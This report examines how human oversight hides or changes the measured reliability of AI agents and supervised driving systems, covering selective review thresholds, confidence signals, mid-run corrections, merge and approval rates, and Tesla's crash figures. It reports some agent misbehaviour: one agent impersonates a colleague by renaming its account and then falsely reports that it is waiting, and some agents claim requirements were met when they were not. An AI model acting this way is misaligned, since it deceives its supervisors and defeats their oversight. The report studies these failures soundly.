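**0.856 = 0.704a + 0.296 × 0.90, so a ≈ 0.84**

About 16% of the audits that nobody checked would therefore be wrong. The published percentages also allow a count of the errors:

| Sonnet 5, second half | Accepted unseen | Sent to a person | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases | 264 | 111 | 375 |
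| AI right | 221 | 61 | 282 |
| AI wrong | 43 | 50 | 93 |

Even a perfect reviewer could catch only the 50 errors among the reviewed cases, so the catch rate can't exceed 54%. With *h* at 0.90, about 11 of the reviewed cases end up wrong. Adding the 43 errors in the unreviewed cases gives about 54 delivered errors.

With selective review, however, 45% of the cases reviewers see would contain an error, compared with 25% if they reviewed everything. People miss more errors when errors are rare, so reviewers should catch a larger share of the errors in those cases.

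GLM-5.2's results show why the researchers required a lower bound. The model was as accurate as GPT-5.5 on the first half, and a threshold that sent very few cases to review seemed to be enough. But its unassisted accuracy was about four points lower on the second half. Its reliability of 76.2% was still above the target, but the lower bound was well below it. Better reviewers couldn't have raised the lower bound enough, because even perfect review of 10.9% of cases would add only about one point. The researchers calculate that GLM-5.2 would have needed a margin of at least 7.5 points, and review of 32% of cases, to qualify.

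Gemini-3.1-Pro used only five distinct confidence values, which left few thresholds to choose from. None reached 81% on the first half without sending every case to a person, so its 90% reliability is just the reviewers' assumed success rate.

Coarse signals also make it risky to compare systems at a single reliability target. Qwen-3.7-Plus and MiniMax-M3 were equally accurate on the first half, and Qwen's confidence better separated right answers from wrong ones. Yet 61.9% of Qwen's answers needed review, compared with 33.9% of MiniMax's, because Qwen's nearest usable threshold overshot the target, giving 87.4% reliability.

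The ceiling also appeared in the results. No system's unreviewed answers reached 90% accuracy at any threshold, so no system could exceed 90% overall. With the five-point margin, even a target of 85% meant aiming for 90%, and people then had to review more than 90% of each system's cases.

### How much depends on the reviewers

The study's main weakness is that it assumed the value of *h* instead of measuring it. The confidence bound reflects uncertainty about the unreviewed cases, but it was calculated as if the reviewers' 90% were exact.

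To show how much depends on this, the researchers report a *break-even* value, the lowest *h* at which a system would still qualify with the same threshold. Each point by which the reviewers fall short lowers the bound by 1 − *c* points, so:

**break-even h = 0.90 − (lower bound − target) / (1 − c)**

Sonnet 5's break-even reviewer accuracy is 0.90 − (0.826 − 0.76)/0.296, or about 0.68. GPT-5.4's is 0.81, and GPT-5.6-Luna's is 0.89, so Luna would fail if reviewers were even slightly less accurate than assumed. A hospital that wants to use Sonnet 5 at this threshold can test whether its own reviewers get at least 68% of the doubtful cases right.

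A hospital that expected worse reviewers from the start would also choose a different threshold. The researchers repeated the whole procedure with other values of *h*. The last column below averages over all 16 systems and 31 targets, from which the 76% results are one selection:

| Assumed *h* | Sonnet 5 reviewed (76% target) | GPT-5.4 reviewed (76% target) | Average reviewed (all systems and targets) |
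|---|---|---|---|
| 0.80 | 41.6% | 68.8% | 76.3% |
| 0.90 | 29.6% | 39.2% | 53.0% |
| 1.00 | 25.6% | 27.2% | 38.9% |

The study's best-known comparison, between Sonnet 5 and GPT-5.4, depends heavily on the reviewers' accuracy, which nobody measured. The difference between the two models almost vanishes if reviewers are perfect and grows to 27 points if they are right 80% of the time.

The benchmark offers a partial check on whether 90% is realistic. Its reference answers came from a vote among three AI models, which had the full decision rules for each question. Clinicians gave verdicts on a sample of 75 cases after reading the models' reports. The models had reached a majority answer in 70 of these cases, and the clinicians agreed with it in 64 (91%). They agreed with all 46 unanimous answers, but with only 18 of the 24 (75%) on which the models had split two to one.

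Selective review sends people the hard cases. If those cases resemble the ones that split the models, *h* could be closer to 75% than to 90%, which would meet Sonnet 5's threshold but not GPT-5.4's. This evidence is weak, since there were only 24 cases and the clinicians may sometimes have been right when the majority was wrong, but it agrees with the experiments on automation bias. Treating *h* as constant also ignores the possibility that one system's mistakes are unusually persuasive.

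The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. An agent can reach the right verdict in an unacceptable way, such as by inferring a diagnosis from a billing code alone. When *READY or Not* counts such answers as failures, the average share of cases needing review rises from 53.0% to 69.8%. At the 76% target, the share rises from about 38% to 100% for both Gemini-3.6-Flash and Gemini-3.5-Flash.

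### Choosing a routing signal

Stated confidence is the easiest signal to get, because one only has to ask the model for it. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (Lin, Lan and colleagues, 2026) also describes signals based on how closely several answers to the same question agree, and on the probabilities the model assigned to the words it produced (its *token probabilities*).

If researchers set the threshold using test cases, as in the READY study, the signal only has to rank cases in a useful order. A common measure of this is the *AUROC*, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher signal than a randomly chosen wrong one. A useless signal scores 0.5 and a perfect one 1. On the first half of the READY cases, scores ranged from 0.56 for Gemini-3.1-Pro to 0.71 for Qwen-3.7-Plus, with 0.60 for GPT-5.4 and 0.68 for Sonnet 5. Even the best signal therefore ranked the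 wrong answer higher in nearly three out of ten pairs.

A model's confidence estimates can rank cases fairly well even when they are far too high. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), a model estimated its chances of settling open conjectures in geometric analysis and then tried to solve them. Its average estimate across 87 problems was 62%, but it solved only 9 (10%). It solved 6 of the 26 problems with the highest estimates and 3 of the other 61, and the estimates had an AUROC of 0.71. Someone with time to check only a few attempted proofs would do well to start with those given the highest estimates, as long as they ignored the percentages themselves.

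The percentages do matter if the threshold comes from a calculation of costs. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, derives a rule for this. Suppose an answer has probability *p* of being right, an error costs *L*, a review costs *k*, and reviewers leave a fraction *ε* of cases wrong. Without review, the expected loss is (1 − *p*)*L*. With review, it is *εL* + *k*. Review is therefore worth its cost only when:

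**p < 1 − ε − k/L**

If a review costs $5 and leaves 10% of cases wrong, it is worthwhile when *p* is below 65% for an error costing $20, or below 89% for one costing $500. A misread letter in a paragraph and a misplaced decimal point in an invoice total should therefore have different thresholds, even within one document. Applying the rule to the conjecture-solving model's raw estimates would produce badly wrong decisions, because it would treat a 10% chance as about 60%.

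Stated confidence may sort cases poorly partly because it reflects a model's commitment to its answer as well as whether the answer is correct. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, had models answer questions and state their confidence. Later, each model saw its own answer again and chose whether to give it to a user or say "I don't know". Stated confidence generally predicted this choice better than it predicted whether the answer was right. In four models that answered without extended reasoning, stated confidence predicted correctness with an AUROC between 0.51 and 0.68, compared with 0.62 to 0.80 for token probabilities. Token probabilities therefore seem to be the better signal, but they aren't available for many deployed models.

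Stated confidence may be even less useful when agents work through long tasks. Lin and colleagues tested it at points along runs of up to 50 steps and found that it didn't consistently beat a baseline that used only the number of steps taken. They also found overconfidence late in runs that didn't show up in whole-run averages.

The answer itself can also help identify doubtful cases. In the READY cases, verdicts of "not enough data" or "medically ambiguous" were right about half the time, compared with 76% for yes or no. The researchers tried sending all such verdicts to a person and using the confidence threshold only for the rest. They expected this to waste reviewers' time, but the average review rate was slightly lower, at 48.9% compared with 53.0% for confidence alone. They suggest that using both kinds of information flexibly would work better than using either alone.

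Agreement between different models also looks promising, because clinicians reached the same verdict in all 46 sampled cases where the models were unanimous. But a sample without errors doesn't rule out future errors, and Lonkar gives a formal bound for this. With 46 cases, the true rate of disagreement could still be about 6%. The clinicians had also read the models' reports, which may have drawn them towards the shared answer.

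### Confident errors

Errors above the threshold, or *confident errors*, limit the catch rate. If *q* is the share of errors that reach a reviewer and reviewers correct a fraction *v* of those, the catch rate for all errors is *qv*. Extra training for reviewers can raise *v* but not *q*.

Confident errors can be common. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) examined question-answering agents from six AI labs. Under its original scoring, the agents had stated a confidence above 80 out of 100 for 120 of 167 wrong answers, or 72%. If people had reviewed only answers with a stated confidence of 80 or lower, they would have seen at most 28% of the errors. Under a provisional rescoring that counted fewer answers as wrong, about half of the errors were still above that threshold and would not have reached a reviewer.

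In one case from the clinical benchmark, a confidence threshold would have accepted wrong answers and sent right ones to a reviewer. A patient with severe liver disease had fluid in the abdomen, and the record contained no test of that fluid, so nobody could confirm or rule out an infection there. The right verdict was "not enough data", but 13 of the 16 systems gave a definite answer, with confidence between 78% and 100%. A threshold of 90% would have accepted six of these wrong answers without review. Two of the three systems that gave the right verdict stated a confidence of 50% or less, so their answers would have gone to a reviewer. Comparing the systems' answers wouldn't have helped much either, because 12 systems gave the same wrong answer.

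A stricter threshold catches some confident errors but requires more review, and it can't separate errors from correct answers with the same stated confidence. Another option is to have reviewers spend some of their time on cases the signal didn't flag. Chohlas-Wood (2026), in *Reducing SNAP Payment Errors at Lower Cost With AI*, simulated this for SNAP, the main food-assistance programme in the United States. An AI would flag wrong payments by state agencies for staff to check before the money goes out. Under a 2025 law, states with payment error rates of 6% or more will have to pay part of the benefits themselves.

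The simulation assumed that the AI would flag 80% of the errors visible in the case file, but none of those that leave no trace there, such as income from a job the applicant never mentioned. In 26 states and the District of Columbia, the error rate started at 6% or higher. Checking only the cases the AI flagged brought 19 of these 27 below 6%. When staff then also checked unflagged cases, starting with those a statistical model rated riskiest, 26 fell below 6%. If the AI had flagged every visible error, checking only flagged cases would have brought just 21 below 6%, because staff would still have missed errors that left no trace in the file.

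Without the flags, ordinary review of risky cases brought 25 of the 27 below 6%, but it typically cost about seven times as much as the combination. These figures depend on assumptions about how well the AI and the staff would perform, and nobody has yet shown that an AI can flag real SNAP errors as reliably as assumed. The advantage of searching unflagged cases depends less on the exact numbers, because it comes from finding errors the AI cannot detect. If agencies choose some of those cases at random, they also get an audit of what the flags miss.

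## Correcting AI agents while they work

An AI agent may take dozens of steps before it produces anything a reviewer could accept or reject. If a person corrects it along the way, every later step starts from the corrected state. There is then no record of what the agent would have delivered alone, as there is with selective review, which begins after the agent has finished.

Suppose an agent is compiling a sales report and picks last year's database at step 8. A human colleague notices at step 10 and names the right one, and the agent completes the other 40 steps without a mistake. The colleague did only about 2% of the work, counted by steps, but saved the whole report. Neither fact gives the agent's error rate without help. Measuring that would require running the task again without the correction, and the agent might then notice the mistake itself at step 30, or pick the right database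 from the start.

### A task of fifty steps

A simple calculation shows how much these corrections can hide. Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability 98%, errors are independent of each other, and any error that stays in the work ruins the task. The chance of getting through 50 steps is:

**0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36**

Now suppose a person checks the work after every ten steps and repairs 90% of the blocks that contain an error. A block of ten steps has no errors with probability 0.98¹⁰, or about 81.7%. The other 18.3% of blocks fail, and one in ten of those stays broken. The chance that all five blocks end up right is:

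**(1 − 0.183 × 0.1)⁵ ≈ 0.91**

The delivered error rate is therefore about 9%, compared with an unassisted error rate of 64%. On average, the person repairs fewer than one block per task, so the agent would appear in the log of a typical run to be working almost alone. Yet 55 of every 100 tasks succeed only because the person makes at least one repair.

Changing the assumptions gives quite different results:

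| Success per step | Human checks | Tasks that succeed |
|---|---|---|
| 98% | None | 36% |
| 98% | Every ten steps, repairing 90% of failed blocks | 91% |
| 98% | Every ten steps, repairing 50% of failed blocks | 62% |
| 98% | Once at the end, repairing 90% of failed tasks | 94% |
| 99.8% | None | 90% |

An unchecked agent that made a tenth as many errors per step would do about as well as the first agent does with five checks.

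In this calculation, a single check at the end does slightly better than five checks along the way, because a task with errors in two blocks needs two successful repairs if a person checks each block, but only one if a person repairs the whole task at once. However, the calculation assumes that 50 steps are no harder to repair than ten. If a final reviewer would repair fewer than about 86% of failed tasks, the five checks do better. The case for checking along the way therefore depends on short stretches of work being easier to check, and taking less effort to redo, than long ones.

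Real tasks also differ in difficulty. Suppose an agent never errs on half of its tasks because they are easy, and gets 96% of steps right on the other half. It still averages 98% per step, but working alone it now completes 56% of tasks instead of 36%. With the same checks every ten steps, it completes 92% instead of 91%. The delivered error rate barely changes, although the agent is much more reliable alone than the first calculation implied.

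The model makes several other assumptions that rarely hold. It assumes that the agent never notices its own mistakes, that the person never spoils a correct block, and that the task has a right answer that doesn't change. It also assumes that once a failed block is repaired, the agent is as reliable as it would be after a good one. Perhaps the most doubtful assumption is that an error is visible at the next check.

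### Errors that surface late

Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, traced errors through 95 failed runs of several multi-agent systems, in which AI agents divide up a task. The language model Claude read each log in full and recorded where the error that caused the failure occurred and when the failure became apparent. Half of these errors occurred in the first 18% of the run. The median gap between the error and the point where the failure became apparent was 67% of the run.

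In a 50-step task, this would put the error at about step 9 and the failure more than 30 steps later. A person who checked at step 10 might see a sensible plan, and the next few blocks might also look fine because they would be consistent with that plan. In 72% of the runs, the log contained evidence against the mistaken belief before the failure, but in 88% of those runs no agent acted on it. A person could have caught many of these errors by reading the log closely, but could easily have missed them when skimming for something obviously broken.

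A failing run can look harmless. In one log from a simulated software company, an agent had to ask a colleague called Alex Turner where some code was stored. It renamed its own chat account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and reported for the remaining 81 turns that it was waiting for a reply. A supervisor who glanced at the latest message during almost any of those turns would have seen a plausible reason for the delay.

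Restarting such a run from an earlier point isn't enough to repair it, because the renamed account would keep its new name. Wang and colleagues judged that restoring the agent's own state to just before the error would have been enough in only 35 of the 95 runs. In 56, the fault was in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. To save the task, a person has to change the plan, and everything the agent does afterwards then depends partly on that person's judgment.

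These results come only from failed runs, so they don't show how often agents make early errors and recover. Claude's readings are also open to dispute. In 37 of 88 runs, it placed the original error before the step that human annotators marked as decisive. Claude and the annotators can reasonably differ, because the annotators were looking for the step whose correction would have prevented the failure, which may come after the first mistake.

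Even with a complete log, people can blame the wrong part of a system. In 26 of 58 failed runs of one system, a content filter stopped the lead agent, and the surrounding software then returned a final answer that no agent had written. Human annotators had mostly blamed these failures on one of the other agents.

### Dividing the credit

Credit for successful work is no easier to divide between people and AI agents. In *Auditable Human-Agent Teams for Autonomous X-ray Experimentation*, Luthra, Pandolfi and colleagues (2026) kept every message from three experiments in which one scientist directed a team of AI agents. The agents mapped films of nanoparticles with a powerful X-ray source at Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York. A lead agent passed work to specialist agents, which operated the instrument, analysed the data, chose where to measure next and plotted the results. The experiments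 took more than 50 hours in total. AI models then reviewed the messages and recorded who had proposed, decided and corrected what.

In the third experiment, the scientist's share of the work depended enormously on the unit:

| What is counted | Scientist's share |
|---|---|
| Text written | Under 1% |
| Messages sent | 17% |
| Errors caught | 18% |
| Ideas proposed | 21% |
| Decisions made | 35% |
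| Errors fixed | 0% |

The scientist noticed problems and left the agents to fix them, so the zero doesn't mean that the scientist corrected nothing. At one point, the lead agent had confirmed that the instrument could move in steps as small as 0.01 millimetres, but the agents hadn't checked that this setting had any effect. The scientist saw on a plot that the measurements still lay on a grid of 0.05 millimetres, and a specialist agent then found and fixed the fault in the program.

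Across the three experiments, 59% to 68% of the corrections involved at least two participants, counting whoever made the error, noticed it or fixed it. Between 52% and 62% of the scientist's decisions drew on an agent's idea or finding. Removing the scientist from the record therefore wouldn't show what the agents would have done alone.

In the three experiments, the scientist caught 12%, 12% and 26% of the specialist agents' recorded errors, and 23%, 5% and 17% of the lead agent's. Overall, the scientist caught about 19%, 9% and 21% of the agents' recorded errors. The true shares were probably lower, because the record omits mistakes that both the scientist and the agents missed.

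The low percentages also don't mean that the scientist was careless, because agents caught most of the recorded errors and the scientist might have noticed some of these later. The errors that the scientist caught often took scientific judgment to spot, such as a drift in the measurements towards the wrong kind of crystal structure. An agent team that caught 80% of its own recorded errors could still have ruined the experiment by missing that drift.

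The agents also corrected the scientist, once when they were given the wrong data folder and once when they were given a measurement value that was off by a factor of ten. If they had simply obeyed, the human intervention would have introduced an error into every later step that used the folder or the value.

The experiments involved one scientist at one facility, and the record is imperfect. A human annotator who checked samples of the reconstructed chains of events confirmed between 62% and 86% of them, depending on the sample. Other AI models confirmed 79% to 94%. The exact shares are uncertain, but the gap between under 1% of the text and about a third of the decisions is too wide for labelling errors to explain.

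### Short runs by design

In the survey by Pan and colleagues, 68% of deployed agents in 2025 ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened, and 47% ran for fewer than five. Short runs limit how far an error can spread and give errors fewer chances to occur. At 98% success per step, an agent completes ten steps without an error 82% of the time, compared with 36% for 50 steps.

The limits are mostly deliberate. Developers said they restricted the number of steps because problems were complex, the agents' plans were unpredictable, and long runs were slow. Of the 20 teams interviewed, 16 gave their agents a fixed sequence of tasks instead of letting them plan freely. One team's agents suggested how to deal with faults in live computer systems, and engineers carried out the suggestions. Another team's agents could read such systems and write bug reports but could not change anything.

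These restrictions help explain how agents could be useful in companies while developers still ranked reliability as their biggest problem. They are also a form of human help that intervention logs don't record. A success rate from one of these deployments applies to tasks that people have already broken into manageable pieces, so it is weak evidence of how the same agent would do on the whole job.

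The survey can't show how common these practices are among all companies. Pan and colleagues first interviewed teams they knew at large technology companies, then widened the search. They advertised the survey at a summit and a meetup on AI agents, in an online course and on social media between July and October 2025. They received 306 valid responses, 86 of them about systems in production or in a pilot phase. Every question was optional, and only 60 of those 86 respondents answered the question about steps.

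The finding that 74% relied on people to judge the output comes from only 31 responses. Even if the sample were random, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 57% to 86%. The researchers describe the 74% as relying primarily on human evaluation, but respondents could choose several methods, and 52% used a language model as a judge. The answers are better evidence that people helped judge the output than that they were the main judges.

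The step counts don't show what the person did at each stop. An eight-step run could have ended because the user corrected a serious error or because the user read the result and asked for something else. The average length of a run therefore isn't a measure of the agent's reliability, although a team that allows longer runs has presumably seen some reason to.

### Returning to a long run

If an agent works for half an hour, the person supervising it will probably do something else in the meantime. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) tested how well people find errors in such conditions. They used Magentic-UI, whose agent works through a web browser. Users can edit the agent's plan, take over the browser and approve important actions. Three studies each involved 12 employees of a large technology company.

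In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. They could intervene whenever they liked, but person and agent together still got many tasks wrong:

| Task | Failed attempts | Completed attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Put a pizza in an online basket | 1 | 9 |
| List all the tuna appetisers on a recipe site | 5 | 10 |
| Work out a family's savings from annual aquarium passes | 10 | 12 |

The agent often couldn't find the aquarium's price for children, and in six attempts it estimated the price. Three participants noticed, but none of them found the correct answer. The repair rate in the 50-step calculation requires a person both to notice an error and to know what to do about it, and here knowing what to do was as much of an obstacle as noticing.

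Some participants noticed a problem but didn't correct it. One saw that the agent wasn't using the aquarium's official website and decided to trust it anyway. Another received five of the six tuna recipes and thought that was good enough. People also changed their minds during the task, for example by adding dishes to an order after seeing the menu. A log would record that as an intervention, although the agent had made no mistake.

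The second study compared ways of summarising a finished run. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers when they saw a flowchart of the agent's actions, and 65% when they saw a list of the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions. Each format came with different tasks, so the gap may partly reflect how hard those tasks were. But participants who accepted wrong answers often said the agent's process had looked reasonable. A flowchart clearly shows that the agent visited the right kinds of pages in a sensible order, but a reader can easily miss that the agent misread one of them.

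For the third study, the researchers built an interface that linked each requirement and assumption to the relevant part of the log. Participants had about five minutes to judge each of eight finished answers, half of which were wrong. They were right 73% of the time with the ordinary log and 77% with the new interface, a difference far too small to be meaningful with 12 people.

The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either version, so the whole improvement came from rejecting two fewer correct answers. Participants found errors faster with the new interface, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. However, they were also more confident when they accepted a wrong answer, averaging 4.8 on a seven-point scale compared with 3.6 with the ordinary log. The researchers suspect that the green ticks beside each requirement raised their confidence.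 The ticks were based on the agent's own account, so a requirement also got one when the agent wrongly reported meeting it.

Participants missed half of the wrong answers, which is a poor result for people who knew their only job was to look for errors. If supervisors repaired half of the failed blocks in the 50-step example, 62% of tasks would succeed instead of 91%. Supervisors might do worse in everyday use, since several participants admitted they wouldn't normally check so carefully, or better on work they know well.

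### Merge rates

Programming offers the most data on agents at work because code-sharing websites record every proposed change. On GitHub, the best-known of these, a developer or an agent proposes a change in a *pull request*, and someone responsible for the project decides whether to *merge* it into the shared code. Agents wrote the first draft of more than 40% of pull requests in September 2026, up from 17% in March, according to GitHub figures in EconoTimes' *More Than 40% of September GitHub Pull Requests Started With an Agent's First Draft* (2026).

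Google says AI generates 75% of its new code and developers then review it, according to The Decoder's *Google says 75 percent of its new code is now written by AI*. The figure shows who wrote the first version, but not how much help the AI had or how much of its code developers kept.

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, reported in October 2026 that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. The laboratory's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), likewise finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research but that "humans remain involved". AI can evidently write most of the code while people still take part in most changes.

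The 88% is not an error rate, because steering could mean a one-line hint that the agent didn't need or a complete change of approach. Developers probably leave AI alone with the easiest changes, so the other 12% doesn't measure how often it succeeds alone either.

Merge rates are harder still to interpret. If a project merges 80 of 100 pull requests from an agent, developers might have merged all 80 unchanged or rewritten 50 of them first. The merge rate is 80% in both cases, but the agent's first draft was good enough 80% of the time in the first case and 30% in the second. Developers may also have rejected some correct changes among the other 20 because the project no longer needed them or somebody else had already solved the problem.

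Automated tests are only a partial way round this. They can score the agent's draft before anyone edits it, but code can pass its tests and still be unacceptable. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, asked maintainers of open-source projects to judge AI-written changes that had passed the tests in a popular coding benchmark. *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) reports that the maintainers would have rejected roughly half of them.

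The agents in that study could not respond to the maintainers' comments, although human contributors normally can. With a round or two of feedback, the agents might have got many more changes accepted. Allowing that feedback would make the comparison fairer to the agents as tools, but the merge rate would partly reflect the maintainers' help.

Merge rates also depend on how strict reviewers are, which can change. *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?* (Awan, 2026) followed 669 developers before and after agents began contributing to their projects. Their reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. The same thing happened among 228 developers on projects without agents, so Awan attributes the shift to wider changes in software development.

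Whatever the cause, a more permissive reviewer will merge more of an agent's changes even if the agent hasn't improved. The developers may have made up for some of the lost scrutiny in other ways. After agents arrived, they tested slightly more and wrote pull request descriptions that were 77% longer, and changes in the control group didn't account for either increase. If tests now catch errors that reviewers used to catch, lighter reviews don't necessarily mean worse code. The merge rate can't show whether code quality has fallen, because a change that someone studied for an hour counts the same as one that someone approved with little scrutiny to clear a backlog.

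### Approvals and interruptions

Many coding agents ask for permission before they run a command or edit a file. Users of Claude Code approve 93% of these requests, according to Anthropic's *Claude Code auto mode* (2026). This would suggest that the agent usually proposes something acceptable if users read every request, but it suggests very little if they approve out of habit. The approval rate alone can't distinguish these cases, since a user who approved everything unread would have a rate of 100%.

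Even careful approval shows only that the user was willing to let the action happen. People will reasonably allow a command that is harmless but useless, so an agent could have every action approved and still fail the task. The errors that Wang and colleagues traced were often bad decisions about what to do next, which users may have trouble noticing when they approve one command at a time.

Many experienced users stop approving actions one by one. Anthropic's study of agent autonomy found that new users of Claude Code let it act without asking in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for newer users.

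Experienced users may approve fewer actions individually and interrupt more often because they have moved from checking each action to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong. If so, the higher interruption rate reflects closer or more skilful supervision, and the agent may be no less reliable than before. But experienced users may also give the agent harder tasks, on which it makes more mistakes. Telling these explanations apart would require comparing users who gave the agent the same task.

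## Driving systems supervised by a person in the car

The crash rate of a supervised car measures the car and the driver together, because when the driver intervenes in time there is no crash to record. The driver may have only a few seconds to act, whereas a programmer who misses an agent's mistake can often undo it later.

Call a situation dangerous if it would end in a crash unless the driver took over. Then:

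**crash rate = dangerous situations per mile × (1 − share the driver rescues)**

If a car gets into one dangerous situation every 1,000 miles and the driver prevents a crash in 99.9% of them, it will crash about once every million miles. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year would have to intervene about once a month, but would crash only about once in 80 years.

If the driver corrects 99.8% of the software's errors in time instead of 99.9%, the crash rate doubles. If the software makes a tenth as many errors, so the driver has to act only about once a year, but the driver corrects only 99% of them, the crash rate stays the same. The experiments on rare errors give some reason to expect drivers to correct a smaller share when errors are rarer, although they tested people searching images, not watching a road.

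The formula leaves out wrongful corrections, such as a needless swerve into another car.

### Tesla's figures for FSD (Supervised)

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, can steer, brake and accelerate on most kinds of road, but the driver has to watch throughout and take over when necessary. Tesla's *Article 39*, a collection of evidence for European regulators, contains the company's most detailed safety data. In North America, cars using FSD on Tesla's newer hardware had 382 major collisions in 1.91 billion miles between January and October 2025, or one per 5.0 million miles. Drive Tesla Canada's *Tesla Releases New FSD Safety Stats After Crossing 8.2 Billion Miles Driven* gives a similar later figure of one per 5.3 million miles.

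Tesla defines a major collision as one that sets off an airbag or another restraint that can't be reset. A minor collision changes the car's speed by at least 8 km/h within 150 milliseconds but sets off no restraint. Tesla counts a collision against FSD if the system was on at any point in the five seconds before impact, so the collision still counts if the driver takes over just before it.

The five-second rule is sensible, but a car at highway speed travels only about 150 metres in that time. If FSD creates a problem and the driver takes control six seconds before the crash, the crash presumably counts as manual driving. A car can also kill a pedestrian without setting off an airbag, and Tesla would not count that as a major collision.

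How good one crash per 5 million miles looks depends heavily on the comparison group. Tesla's data allow several:

| Comparison group | Major collisions per mile, relative to FSD |
|---|---|
| Older Teslas without active safety features, driven manually | 5.9 times |
| Teslas with active safety features, driven manually | 2.5 times |
| The same, adjusted to FSD's mix of roads | 2.0 times |

Active safety features include automatic emergency braking and collision warnings. Adjusting for road type matters because FSD drove 63% of its miles on highways, where major collisions are rarest, compared with 46% for manual drivers. If manual drivers of the newer cars had driven FSD's mix of roads at their usual crash rates, they would have had about 750 major collisions, compared with FSD's 382.

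Tesla's advertising used a more flattering comparison, with the average American vehicle. In *New Tesla FSD safety data*, Koopman, a researcher on the safety of automated vehicles, examines the company's claim of "7x fewer major collisions" and concludes that none of the headline claims hold up under scrutiny.

The US average is a weak benchmark. On its safety page, Tesla says it calculated this average by dividing the miles driven by all vehicles by the number of vehicles in police-reported crashes where at least one passenger vehicle needed towing. This probably makes ordinary driving look worse next to Tesla's airbag count, because a car can need a tow without its airbags deploying and the count includes the other vehicles in the crash. Leaving out crashes that are never reported to the police has the opposite effect. Tesla acknowledges that such differences could bias the average in either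 direction, and says its argument relies on the comparison with other Teslas.

That comparison is much better, because the cars are alike and record crashes the same way. With FSD on, major collisions were 45% less frequent on highways and 40% to 69% less frequent on the other three road types. These differences are too large to be due to chance. Tesla spent several months checking the data with RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority.

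The main objection is that drivers choose when to use FSD. Tesla says it couldn't adjust for traffic, weather, time of day or how complicated the driving was, and that its results aren't causal estimates. If people switch FSD off in a snowstorm or a chaotic car park, the hardest miles count as manual. For this to explain the whole difference, the miles people chose for FSD would have to be about half as dangerous as the manual miles on the same type of road. That is a large gap but not an absurd one, since in the manual data a mile on a local street is nearly five times as dangerous as a mile on a highway.

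### The driver's part in Tesla's figures

If the whole difference is real, an owner who intends to supervise carefully has a good reason to use FSD. Tesla promises a lower risk of collision when FSD is on "and under your active supervision", as quoted in Tesla North's *Tesla Adds Real-Time FSD Miles Counter With Big Safety Claims* (2025). Tesla also tells the European regulators that the driver's ability to take over contributes to its low collision rates, and that it would be a mistake to judge FSD only by how well it carries out manoeuvres.

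But the crash rate says very little about how FSD would do alone. Applying the formula to one major collision per 5 million miles gives:

| Share of major collisions the driver prevents | Major collisions if nobody took over |
|---|---|
| 50% | One per 2.5 million miles |
| 90% | One per 500,000 miles |
| 99% | One per 50,000 miles |
| 99.9% | One per 5,000 miles |

Manual drivers of newer Teslas, on the same mix of roads, had about one major collision per 2.5 million miles. So FSD alone is more dangerous than a person driving a similar car if supervisors prevent more than about half of the major collisions it would otherwise have, a share that can't be determined from the crash data.

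The same problem affects trends. FSD's rate of major collisions on each type of non-highway road was about 40% lower in 2025 than in 2024, which could mean better software, more careful drivers or easier trips. Tesla says drivers also disengaged FSD less often. If necessary takeovers and crashes both became rarer, dangerous situations must have become rarer too, which would be strong evidence that the software had improved. But the study Tesla cites for the fall in disengagements is about driver fatigue.

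Tesla also reports events short of a crash. Automatic emergency braking came on 74% to 84% less often with FSD than in manual driving, depending on the type of road. This is encouraging, but a driver who takes over early prevents the emergency braking as well as the crash.

Tests on fixed routes in six European cities come closer to measuring the software, because each interaction with a roundabout or crossing counts as a pass or a failure even if there is no collision. FSD passed 98.9% of 6,974 roundabout tests, which implies about 77 failures. Tesla classed none of the failures across its 230,000 tests as safety-critical. However, fixed routes leave out much of the variety of ordinary driving.

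### What the federal crash reports add

Tesla and other manufacturers must also report certain crashes to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US road safety regulator. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires them to report a crash involving a driver-assistance system like FSD if the system was on within 30 seconds of the crash and somebody died or went to hospital, an airbag went off, or a car struck a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user. This covers some cases that Tesla's five-second rule and airbag test exclude. However, manufacturers no longer have to report crashes of these cars that led only to a tow, according to Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program*.

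The reports are useful for finding individual crashes but poor for calculating rates. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla's record month*, counts 236 Tesla driver-assistance crashes in July 2026, four of them fatal. This total combines FSD with Autopilot, Tesla's older and simpler system. Companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the software version and the description of the crash, so outsiders often can't tell what the driver did. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, had the same problem when they looked into further deaths.

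A record number of crashes isn't surprising when use is growing quickly. FSD had 1.74 million active subscriptions in the third quarter of 2026, 67% more than a year earlier, according to *特斯拉加速切割“旧故事”，马斯克回应“FSD入华* (苏, 2026), a Tencent News article on Tesla's results. NHTSA warns that its crash counts aren't adjusted for miles driven. It also says that manufacturers whose cars send back detailed data will learn of, and so report, more crashes than those that rely on customers to tell them.

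Motorhead (2026), in *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans*, argues from the federal reports that FSD is getting worse. The newsletter counts 950 Tesla driver-assistance crashes with airbag deployments between January and September 2026, up from about 350 a year earlier, and says crashes have increased faster than miles driven.

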